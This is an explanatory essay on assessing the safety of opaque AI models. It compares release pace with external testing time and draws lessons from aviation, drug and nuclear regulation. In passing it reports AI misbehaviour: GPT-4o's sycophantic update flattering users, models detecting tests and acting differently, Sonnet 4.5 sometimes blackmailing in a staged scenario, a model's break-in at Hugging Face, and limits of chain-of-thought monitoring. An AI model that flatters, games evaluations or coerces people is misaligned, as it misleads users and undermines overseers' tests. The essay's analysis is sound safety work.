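It is a further step from saying that nobody understands a system to saying that it is dangerous. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, set out one version of that step on the wiki of AI Impacts, a research group. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or future.) The argument runs:

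1. People have so far developed technology largely by understanding the relevant mechanisms.
2. Developers make AI systems by repeatedly adjusting random ones towards the behaviour they want, so they don't understand the mechanisms that the systems end up using.
3. Systems whose mechanisms nobody understands are more likely to have undesired consequences than well-understood ones.
4. If such systems are powerful, the undesired consequences may be catastrophic.

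Grace and colleagues list two counterarguments. First, step 1 may be false, because some fields, such as drug development, seem to proceed by trial and error with little understanding of mechanisms. Second, the argument compares risks without establishing how large they are. If a well-understood system had a one in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe, and opacity made a catastrophe 100 times more likely, the chance would still be only one in 100,000. The four steps are consistent with these numbers and with far worse ones, so the argument can't show that the risk to humanity is large.

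Most of the disagreement is about step 3. A good reason to believe it is that an engineer who knows why a valve opens can work out what it will do in a frost nobody has tested, while someone who has only test results can't. But understanding a system doesn't guarantee that it's safe, since someone who writes a computer virus may understand every line of its code.

The commenter who compared developers to rocket engineers pointed out that people live comfortably with many things they can't explain simply, including the weather, the immune system and other people's brains. Others in the thread replied that nobody built the weather, and that human brains come with mostly familiar preferences and no superhuman abilities. These replies explain why the examples are reassuring. People have centuries of experience with storms and with each other, which largely makes up for the lack of an explanation.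 Step 3 is therefore plausible when everything else is equal, but an opaque product with a long record may be safer than a transparent one with none.

### The defence of opaque tools

Drugs are the usual example of an opaque product that people accept. A commenter in the LessWrong thread grouped trained AI models with most drugs and cultivated plants, because nobody can easily say why any of them behaves as it does. The commenter put bridges, aircraft and ordinary software in another category, because engineers can explain their behavior.

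Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a broader case in *In defense of the black box*, a 2019 article in *Science*. She thought a black box was worth using when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one. Researchers in her field spend long hours outlining structures in microscope images by hand, and an AI system that gets a few pixels wrong can save most of that labour. She also thought people should use a black box when it gives the best results available, and cited systems that help radiologists find cancers. Finally, she thought black boxes could be a source of ideas. A system trained to diagnose eye disease from pictures of the retina also turned out to identify the patient's sex, which led researchers to ask how male and female retinas differ.

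Holm noted that people routinely accept each other's judgement without knowing how the brain produced it. But she assumed that users can work out how serious errors would be and say what the best result is, and she warned that AI systems can be biased and can fail on material unlike their training data. All her examples of tools in use do a single job. A general-purpose model's errors can range from a clumsy poem to a wrong dose of medicine, and its developer often doesn't know how serious an error would be in a given use.

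*black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by mathbabe, gives a blunter defence of checking algorithms from the outside. It argues that explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should stop asking how an algorithm works and test whether it harms people. This is good advice for a system that decides on loans, where an auditor can compare the decisions with what happened to the applicants. It works less well for rare disasters, because by the time an auditor can observe the harm, it is too late to prevent it.

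*All Boxes Are Black* (2020) quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who asks a cancer patient to choose between an AI surgeon that can't explain itself but cures 90% of its patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%. Most people would presumably choose the AI. The data specialist Vicki Boykis jokingly replied with a choice between two opaque AI surgeons that both cure 80%, one running on outdated software and the other on spreadsheet formulas. Her joke raises a serious concern, because a cure rate describes past operations and a patient also needs to know that the system will keep working.

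Hinton assumes in his question that the 90% cure rate is known. To know it, someone must have counted the cures among patients like the one now choosing, operated on by the same surgeon, with the surgeon in the same condition.

### When is an opaque product acceptable?

Opacity doesn't by itself make a product unsafe. It removes one way to show that the product is safe, so the remaining evidence has to be good enough on its own. With drugs, that evidence depends on four conditions: the product stays the same, the trials resemble how people use it, the harm it can do is limited, and someone watches for problems after release.

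A pill on sale contains the same compound as the pill in the trial. AI companies, however, replace their models frequently, and they can change the instructions, tools and filters around a model at any time. A developer could keep a tested version unaltered to offer the same assurance as a drug maker, since a model's parameters don't change on their own. But even a single release may behave in several ways. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as high-risk. This precaution is sensible, but it requires testers to examine both settings.

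The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose a company gives a drug to 3,000 patients and none of them suffers liver failure. If the true rate of liver failure were p, the chance of seeing no cases would be (1 − p)^3,000. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.1%, so the company can be fairly confident that the rate is lower than that. The calculation doesn't require knowing how the drug works, but it does assume that later patients will resemble those in the trial and take the drug in the same way.

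A tester can do the same calculation for a model that passes 3,000 tests, but the result applies only to requests of the kind tested, and nobody has a list of everything people will ask a general-purpose model to do. Even a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures a day if people made a million such requests daily. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Sonnet 4.5 normally never resorts to blackmail in one staged scenario, but it sometimes did after Anthropic suppressed its internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional". OpenAI's simulation with its own programming tasks comes closer to a realistic trial, but only for programming at OpenAI.

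The comparison with drugs is weakest on the limit on harm. As a commenter on *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* noted, a drug doesn't endanger people unless they take it. Antibiotics are a partial exception, because they breed resistant bacteria. But a model can harm people who have never used it. According to OpenAI, Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Any limits on such harm come mainly from the system around the model and from training it to refuse. The same model would come much closer to meeting this condition if it were confined to summarising documents, with no internet access and a person checking each summary.

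Surveillance after release is the condition that AI companies are best placed to meet. Drug companies depend heavily on doctors and patients to report side effects, whereas an AI company can inspect the use of its service directly. OpenAI runs automated monitoring on all external use of Astra that involves tools. These monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, so they lose some of their value as the chain of thought becomes less informative. According to Axios, a researcher who analysed an OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, said that agents generate too much activity for humans to monitor without more AI. The company keeps the monitoring records unless it decides to share them. A developer that publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download can't monitor how people use the copies or recall them when something goes wrong.

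## Do new AI models arrive faster than they can be examined?

A long record can build trust in an opaque product, but only if the product stays in use long enough to have one. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and seven numbered successors within the next 13 months. The table leaves out the smaller and the more expensive versions that OpenAI offered under the same numbers.

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous release |
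|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (preview) | 26 June 2026 | 64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 69 |

The average gap is 56 days. The dates up to April 2026 come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Leaving out GPT-5.3-Codex, which was mainly for programming, would make the average gap longer. Anthropic released its largest models at a similar pace, an average of 62 days apart from Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 came only 12 days after Opus 4.8. Including Anthropic's smaller models lowers the average to 39 days.

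Epoch AI also combines more than 50 standard tests into a single index of capability. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and leaders held it for a median of about seven weeks. These changes mostly measure competition. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, even one smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. In June 2026 Fable 5 missed the top place by 0.3 points, although the uncertainty range for its score was 11 points wide. The number of models matters more to the people who examine them than which one leads. The index covers 168 models released since January 2023, or about four a month.

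Even eight weeks of public use leaves a record of how a model behaves. A popular chatbot has so many conversations that its common faults show up within days. Harms that build up slowly are harder to catch, because many users will have moved on to another model before anyone can study what a year of daily conversations does to them.

### How long outside testers get

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked companies for the longest period of continuous access that any outside tester had before release. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI (for GPT-5.5) and Google DeepMind (for Gemini 3.1 Pro) both answered more than two weeks and at most three. The index has no figure for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Z.ai said it had commissioned no such tests of its latest model, and the institute found no public mention of any at DeepSeek,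 Alibaba or Mistral.

In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI gave the same answer for GPT-5, but Google DeepMind had given testers between three and five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI had given them more than five weeks with Grok 4. Google DeepMind's shorter period for Gemini 3.1 Pro may be reasonable, because the company regards the model as an update to Gemini 3 Pro and not as a new flagship.

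A team that needs three weeks can therefore finish with one OpenAI model before the next one appears. But the same few organisations test for several companies. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, examined GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. The UK's AI Security Institute examined GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Muse Spark, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 all came out between 8 and 23 April 2026. A simple calculation shows how the work adds up:

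workload = number of developers × weeks per test ÷ weeks between releases

If each test takes three weeks and a developer releases a model every eight weeks, testing that developer's models fills 38% of a team's time. Three such developers would fill 113%, so a team that can test only one model at a time falls further behind with every release. The team could hire more people, skip some models or do less on each. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, skipped GPT-5.5, citing limited capacity and a pilot project in which it assesses OpenAI's risks at regular intervals, regardless of what the company is releasing.

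Some evidence takes longer than three weeks to collect. In a human uplift trial, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without the model's help. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run such a trial on the flagship model the institute assessed. Anthropic had run them on Opus 4.6 but not on Opus 4.7, which came out ten weeks later. Google DeepMind's safety report cites a laboratory trial with novices, but the Google model in that trial was Gemini 2.5 Pro. This doesn't prove that the companies ran out of time, since they may have thought the older results were good enough.

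The survey also leaves out the developers' own testing, which can start during training. But employees can start using a model early too. OpenAI said that many of its staff had begun using GPT-5.5 before outside testers finished testing it.

### Changes that keep the old name

The release dates understate how often the product changes, because a developer can retrain a model or change its instructions, tools and filters without renaming it. Epoch AI's list includes April, June and September 2025 versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Programmers can often request a particular version by its date, but people using a chat app usually get whichever version the company is running that day.

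Model updates cause problems for companies that build products on somebody else's model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the safety case for a railway or a nuclear plant largely holds until the next design change. The owner of an AI product may not know when its design has changed, because the supplier can update the model without notice. Suppose an insurer tests a claims assistant in March and the supplier updates the underlying model in April. The test results then describe the old version of the assistant, even though the insurer hasn't changed its own software.

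A model can change between the last test and the release. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor" adjustments to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that its published summary hadn't mentioned them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta said they had released the version they tested.

Legislators have begun to address changes to existing models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model (one of the most capable) or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same trigger. But a developer may not know in advance whether a modification is substantial, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-4o.

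### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o became available in ChatGPT in May 2024. Over the next year, OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one that went wrong, which the company released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

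The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a new score to the reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. To illustrate the risk with invented numbers, suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.5 on the new one, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. On the main score alone, training favours honesty. If the two scores count equally, the honest answer averages 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75, so training favours flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

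OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it had the same bias as the training and was poorly suited to catching the fault. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec discourages it and staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI weighed the favourable results against the testers' unease and decided to release the update.

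By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by 29 April and that Sam Altman promised the same for paying users later that day.

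OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to let problems such as sycophancy and deception block a launch. The explanation of the cause comes from OpenAI itself, but it is fairly credible because it includes a decision the company calls wrong.

### What evidence about one version says about the next

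Most of what OpenAI knew about the earlier GPT-4o was probably still true after the update. The difficulty was knowing which parts. Let q be the probability that an update leaves some dangerous behaviour unchanged. The probability that the new version has the behaviour is then

q × (probability for the old version) + (1 − q) × (probability if the behaviour may have changed)

In the earlier example, a clean test result lowered a tester's estimate of the probability that a model would do some dangerous thing from 20% to about 7%. Suppose each update has a 90% chance of leaving that behaviour unchanged, and that otherwise the estimate returns to 20%. After one update the estimate is about 8%, so the old test is still nearly as informative as before. After five updates without a new test, the chance that none of them changed the behaviour is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the estimate has risen to about 12%.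 The weak point in this calculation is the 90% figure. Engineers can often estimate such a figure for a machine by tracing which parts a change affects, but nobody can do that reliably for a model whose workings are mostly unknown.

Developers fill the gap by comparing models. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic called the risk that Opus 4.7 would pursue harmful aims of its own "very low", partly because the model behaved much like Opus 4.6 and was less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already assessed. This argument is sensible as long as the weaker model is weaker at everything that matters. But in tests of whether it could run political manipulation campaigns, Opus 4.7 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on both tasks and higher than Mythos Preview on one. Anthropic found this by rerunning the tests, and concluded that a person would still have to direct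 most of the steps. The comparison also had to account for who could use the model. Because Opus 4.7 went on general release, Anthropic added two routes to harm that it hadn't considered for Mythos Preview, through other AI developers' research and through major governments.

Evidence that a model is too weak to be dangerous doesn't apply to a stronger one. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how developers had come to rely on such evidence and how quickly it was running out. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, appeared in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the questions about correcting laboratory instructions, where experts scored 79%. For some risks, developers have since had to stop arguing that their models are too weak to be dangerous. OpenAI now treats GPT-5.5 as highly capable in biology and computer attacks.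 Anthropic gives Opus 4.7 stronger protections because it can't confidently rule out that the model could help produce known chemical or biological weapons. The case for releasing these models therefore depends more on their safeguards, some of which a developer can change in an afternoon.

Accurate audit findings about an AI system may also become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the system for changes in behavior. Auditors would then not have to start again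 with every release, but someone would still have to decide which changes invalidate which findings.

### How regulators treat changed aircraft and medical software

Aircraft makers face that question whenever they modify a design. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a design by issuing a type certificate. A maker that changes the design can usually apply to amend the certificate and focus on what is new. If the change is significant, the affected parts must generally meet current safety rules, while unaffected parts may follow older ones. One test of significance is whether the assumptions behind the original certificate still hold.

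The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can fail. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in 2017 as an amendment to that certificate. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down when this happened. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the stabiliser on the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and act at lower speeds. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and pilots' manuals didn't describe it. Boeing assumed that if the software misfired, pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a fault 737 crews already had a procedure for, and respond within seconds.

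Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing hadn't tested how crews would cope with the other alarms the same failure would set off. An international panel of aviation authorities recommended that regulators judge every change by its effect on the whole aircraft. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors and limited how often it could act.

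OpenAI and Boeing made a similar mistake, though GPT-4o's update did far less harm. OpenAI tested changes that looked good separately and overlooked their combined effect. Boeing relied on a procedure that had worked on earlier 737s, although the new software had changed the emergency pilots would face. The FAA already had a rule about outdated assumptions, but it helps only if someone notices that one is outdated.

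The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also regulates medical devices, has a method designed for software that changes often. Manufacturers normally need new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 change in the law, they can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the intended changes, explains how they will make and test each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

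Suppose a program finds lung tumours in scans, and its maker wants to retrain it for new scanners. The plan might allow the new version into hospitals only if it finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of scans, with no more false alarms than before. A chatbot's developer could set similar limits on particular failures, such as requiring that a new version agree with false statements no more often than the old one. That test might have stopped the GPT-4o update, but only if somebody had thought to include it. A rule requiring outside review of any new source of reward would have applied even if nobody had thought of sycophancy. The FDA's condition about intended use is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single intended use.

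### Why a fast pace may still be manageable

Releases are frequent partly because each one is a smaller step. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 2.1 points higher than GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 added 0.4 and GPT-5.5 another 2.4. All three differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. If a developer combined these changes into one annual release, testers would have more time but a much bigger change to examine. They would also find it harder to tell which part of it had caused a fault. However, the index measures capability, and a model's behaviour can get much worse while its score barely changes.

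Successive models also share training methods, test suites and the staff who know their weak points. Anthropic kept the computer-security tests it had used on Mythos Preview so that it could compare Opus 4.7 with it. Running an existing automated test on a new model takes far less work than designing the test did. Reusing a test helps only until models reach the top of its scale, and Anthropic reports that the latest models have already reached it on nearly all of its tests based on hacking competitions.

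Developers can also limit the harm from a fault by releasing a model in stages. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes let volunteers try an update first. But staged access works only if the developer measures the right thing, and OpenAI had already tried the sycophantic update on a small group before releasing it. The quick withdrawal is better evidence for this side of the argument, because OpenAI replaced the faulty version within days, whereas airlines couldn't fly the 737 MAX for 20 months.

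A model that anyone can download offers no such remedy, and this has led to at least one delay. In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's planned downloadable model to allow more safety tests, though no regulator had ordered the delay. OpenAI released it on 5 August. Companies had also promised to pause if a model proved too dangerous, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers say that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned those promises, in some cases by making a pause depend on what their competitors do.

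## How did older engineering fields settle what counts as safe?

The promises that AI companies have weakened were voluntary, and no regulator had tied them to an agreed level of risk. Makers of boilers, aircraft, nuclear plants, medicines and industrial control systems must meet agreed standards. Stuart Russell had fields like these in mind when he told the US Senate that AI developers should have to show that a product is safe before they sell it. These fields work roughly that way today, but none of them began that way, and "safe" means quite different things from one field to another.

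| Field | What "safe" means | Unit | Who set it | How a maker or operator shows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | The metal could bear several times the working pressure | Ratio of bursting pressure to working pressure | American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), backed by state laws | Calculation, approved materials, a pressure test and regular inspection |
| Large aircraft | Each catastrophic failure condition is "extremely improbable", and no single failure causes one | About one per billion flight hours | British regulators, later the FAA and its European counterpart | Analysis of possible failures, supported by tests |
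| Nuclear plants (UK) | Risk is as low as reasonably practicable. More than 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and below 1 in 1,000,000 inspectors ask for nothing more | Chance of death per person per year | Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) | A safety case |
| Nuclear plants (US) | The plant adds no more than 0.1% to existing risks of accidental death and cancer death | Share of existing risk | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Compliance with detailed rules, with risk analysis as a check |
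| Medicines | Benefits outweigh risks for a stated use | None; regulators make a judgement | US Congress and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Laboratory studies and clinical trials |
| Programmable control systems | Dangerous failures are rare enough for the job | Safety integrity level, from 1 to 4 | International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) | Failure calculations for hardware, prescribed working methods for software |

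### How the definitions work

A boiler's wall has to hold back steam, and the pressure that would burst it depends on a few things that anyone can measure. ASME's first boiler code, from 1914, set the highest permitted working pressure with a formula:

working pressure = (tensile strength × wall thickness × joint efficiency) ÷ (inside radius × factor of safety)

Tensile strength is the pull at which the steel breaks, and joint efficiency is the strength of the riveted seam as a fraction of the solid plate's strength. Suppose a boiler has a radius of 30 inches, walls half an inch thick, a seam 80% as strong as the plate, and steel that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch. It should burst at about 733 pounds per square inch. With a factor of safety of 5, the owner may run it at no more than about 147.

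The factor of safety covers what the formula leaves out, such as corrosion and flaws in the steel. Engineers chose it from experience rather than calculating it from a tolerable number of deaths, and ASME has lowered it as materials and inspection have improved. An inspector also tests the boiler by filling it with water and raising the pressure above the working level. Water stores much less energy than steam, so a boiler that fails the test leaks or splits but doesn't explode.

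The aircraft figure does come from a rate of accidents. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for makers of large aircraft, traces the figure to British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. Severe accidents from such faults should therefore happen less than once in 10 million hours. Checking every possible hazard against that total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

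(1 in 1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls, regardless of which faults cause it. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The famous figure, which the FAA adopted in 1982, therefore applies to each catastrophic condition, not to the whole aircraft. Less severe conditions are allowed to occur more often, up to about once in 10 million hours if they could kill a few people, and once in 100,000 hours if they would cause injuries at worst.

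One aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours, so makers calculate its failure rate from those of its parts. In an example from the FAA guidance, a part fails once in 100,000 hours, so it has a 2.5 in 100,000 chance of failing on a flight of two and a half hours. Its backup fails unnoticed once in a million hours, and mechanics check it every 10 hours, so the chance that it is already broken is at most about 1 in 100,000. If the two failures are independent, the chance of losing both on one flight is 2.5 in 10 billion, or 1 in 10 billion per hour.

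Multiplying the failure probabilities of two parts gives the wrong answer if one event can disable both, so the FAA has aircraft makers look for fires, lightning strikes and burst tyres that might do so. It also bars any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, almost regardless of how unlikely that failure is. If experience indicates that a catastrophic failure can occur, a calculation that puts its probability below one in a billion does not satisfy the FAA.

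Nuclear regulators measure the risk of death per year instead of failures per hour. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, sets 1 in 10,000 a year as the level above which an individual's risk of death from radiation in an accident is unacceptable. Below 1 in 1,000,000 a year, ONR's inspectors should not seek further improvements. Between the two figures, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, a duty that applies in law at every level of risk. ONR has separate figures for accidents that could kill 100 people or more.

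Neither line has legal status. An old plant may run above the upper line for a while if its operator shows that no practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk. ONR has traced its earlier accident targets to arguments at public inquiries and to government policy statements about the risks of different activities.

The American goals date from 1986. According to the NRC's history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the commission wanted people near a plant to bear "no significant additional risk", which it defined with two numerical goals. For an average person living within a mile, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people in the surrounding area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk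 from all other causes. If other accidents kill 5 people in 10,000 each year, a plant may add a risk of 5 in 10 million. Because the first goal is a percentage of other accident risks, it would be stricter for the same reactor in a country where fewer people die in other accidents.

The NRC notes that the policy statement "was not a regulation", although it influenced later decisions about which improvements to require. In both countries, then, the best-known numbers are guides to judgement.

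Regulators judge the safety of medicines without a numerical limit. The FDA considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its known risks for the use on its label. A drug that damages the heart may be acceptable for a deadly cancer but not for a headache. The company tests the drug in animals, then in a few volunteers, then in larger trials. Doctors in the United States may prescribe an approved drug for other uses, but the FDA hasn't weighed the benefits and risks of those uses.

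The IEC's standard for programmable safety equipment, IEC 61508, grades each protective function by how dependable it must be. For a function that people rarely need, such as an emergency shut-down, the levels are:

| Safety integrity level | Permitted chance of failure each time it is needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
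| 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

The engineer picks the level by comparing the risk without protection with the risk people will tolerate. A pressure valve that must reduce the risk by a factor of 150 may fail no more than once in 150 demands, which puts it at level 2. Engineers can calculate whether the hardware reaches that level. Software faults are human mistakes, so for software the standard instead requires more rigorous design, review and testing at each higher level.

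### Did the definition come before the use?

Steamboats began to carry paying passengers in the United States in 1807. Congress passed its first law on boiler inspection in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852, after many fatal explosions. The stronger law was in force when the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi in 1865 and more than 1,100 people died. Proper rules for boilers on land took even longer. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts introduced boiler rules two years later, and ASME's national code followed in 1914, more than a century after the first commercial steamboat.

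The American drug law also followed a disaster. Patients had been taking sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, as a powder or tablets, and in 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company wanted to sell it as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which poisons the kidneys. The company checked the flavour, appearance and smell of the product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, but not its toxicity. The elixir killed more than 100 people that autumn, many of them children.

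Selling an untested drug was legal, so the FDA could seize the product only because its label was false. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none. In June 1938 Congress passed a law that required companies to show a drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required proof that drugs worked, so companies had to provide evidence of both benefit and risk.

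Nuclear reactors came closer to having a definition of "safe" before they entered commercial use. A 1954 law required "adequate protection" for the public and left the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, to define the term. The commission couldn't calculate the probability of an accident. According to the NRC history, nobody had a method for quantifying the safety of the main type of reactor until 1975. By then the United States had been generating commercial nuclear power for 18 years.

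People had proposed limits in the meantime. F. R. Farmer of the UK's Atomic Energy Authority suggested one in 1967, based on how often an accident might happen and how much radioactive iodine it would release. In 1973 the American commission's staff suggested a limit of less than one serious accident per million years of reactor operation. Three years later the commission's safety advisers proposed the same figure but defined a serious accident differently, as one with consequences like the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

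The NRC adopted none of these. After part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the president's inquiry urged the NRC to explain how safe a reactor should be. The NRC's advisers drafted trial goals in 1980, and the NRC issued a version in 1983 for two years of evaluation and a final one in 1986. The final version dropped a trial limit of one large core melt per 10,000 years of reactor operation, which would have allowed up to one melt a century with 100 reactors running.

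During the evaluation, the NRC's staff compared the goals with some of the agency's past decisions and found them mostly consistent. The result depended on how the staff applied the goals and treated uncertainty, so it isn't strong evidence that the earlier decisions were right. It does suggest that the goals largely formalized a level of safety that regulators had already reached by judgement. The aircraft figure similarly began with an estimate of how often aircraft were already crashing. Programmable controllers had been running factory machines for nearly 30 years before the IEC began to publish IEC 61508 in 1998.

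So AI isn't the only technology that people have used before defining what counts as safe. The more important difference may be what regulators did in the meantime. The Atomic Energy Commission had no numerical safety target, but it required every plant to have a licence before operating. Its engineers assumed that accidents would be worse than they expected, surrounded reactors with containment buildings and kept plants away from large populations. Massengill needed no permission and did no toxicity tests. AI developers fall between the two. Most large developers test their models for dangerous abilities, but in the United States they don't need a licence to release them.

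Regulators also keep changing their definitions. ONR (2026) proposes to replace the term "numerical targets" with "risk indicators", because inspectors use the figures to decide where to concentrate and operators are not meant to treat them as goals. It would also raise the level below which inspectors ignore routine radiation outside a site from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. ONR plans to publish the new edition by the end of 2026, and until then its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) remains in use. It expects to revise the framework again after a government panel reports on how much nuclear risk people should tolerate. Britain's first nuclear power station opened 70 years ago, and its regulator is still revising what counts as safe. If AI developers had to wait for a definition that nobody would want to revise, they would face a requirement that the nuclear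 industry has never met.

### Could AI afford to learn the same way?

A supporter of stricter rules can accept all of this history and still object to repeating it with AI. Boiler explosions killed people nearby, and boilers spread slowly enough that engineers could learn from each explosion before many more boilers were in use. AI spreads much faster, and one failure might do far more damage.

AI leaves regulators less time than steamboats did. Congress had 45 years between the first commercial steamboat and its stronger inspection law, whereas ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users within two and a half years. But Massengill shipped Elixir Sulfanilamide across the country in a few weeks, and FDA inspectors still limited the deaths by tracing the bottles and recovering most of the 240 gallons the company had made. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update even faster, but no developer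 can recall a model that people have downloaded. So whether developers can safely correct AI after release depends at least as much on how they distribute it as on how fast people adopt it.

Boiler accidents were local, but accidents in some older fields were not. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 spread radioactive material over much of Europe. Engineers had long known that a reactor could do this, so they couldn't accept accidents as a way to learn. They tried to work out in advance what could go wrong and built in several barriers against it. General-purpose models also differ from boilers in that every copy of a model has the same faults, while one boiler may have a cracked seam when others are sound. Aircraft of one design share its faults too, which is why regulators grounded every 737 MAX after two crashes.

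Learning from failure requires failures that people notice and survive. Many harms from chatbots, such as bad advice, flattery and biased decisions, fit that description. For these, the history of boilers and medicines is encouraging, although early users were hurt before the rules were written. The same method can't set a limit for an AI-assisted pandemic, because even one would be too many. Reactor engineers had the same difficulty with core melts, so they calculated the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, but nobody has an equivalent list of parts and failure rates for a general-purpose model.

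### What made a definition possible

These fields succeeded in defining safety partly because they had some of four things:

- a known function
- a stable design
- a physical model that predicts failures
- a record of accidents or trials

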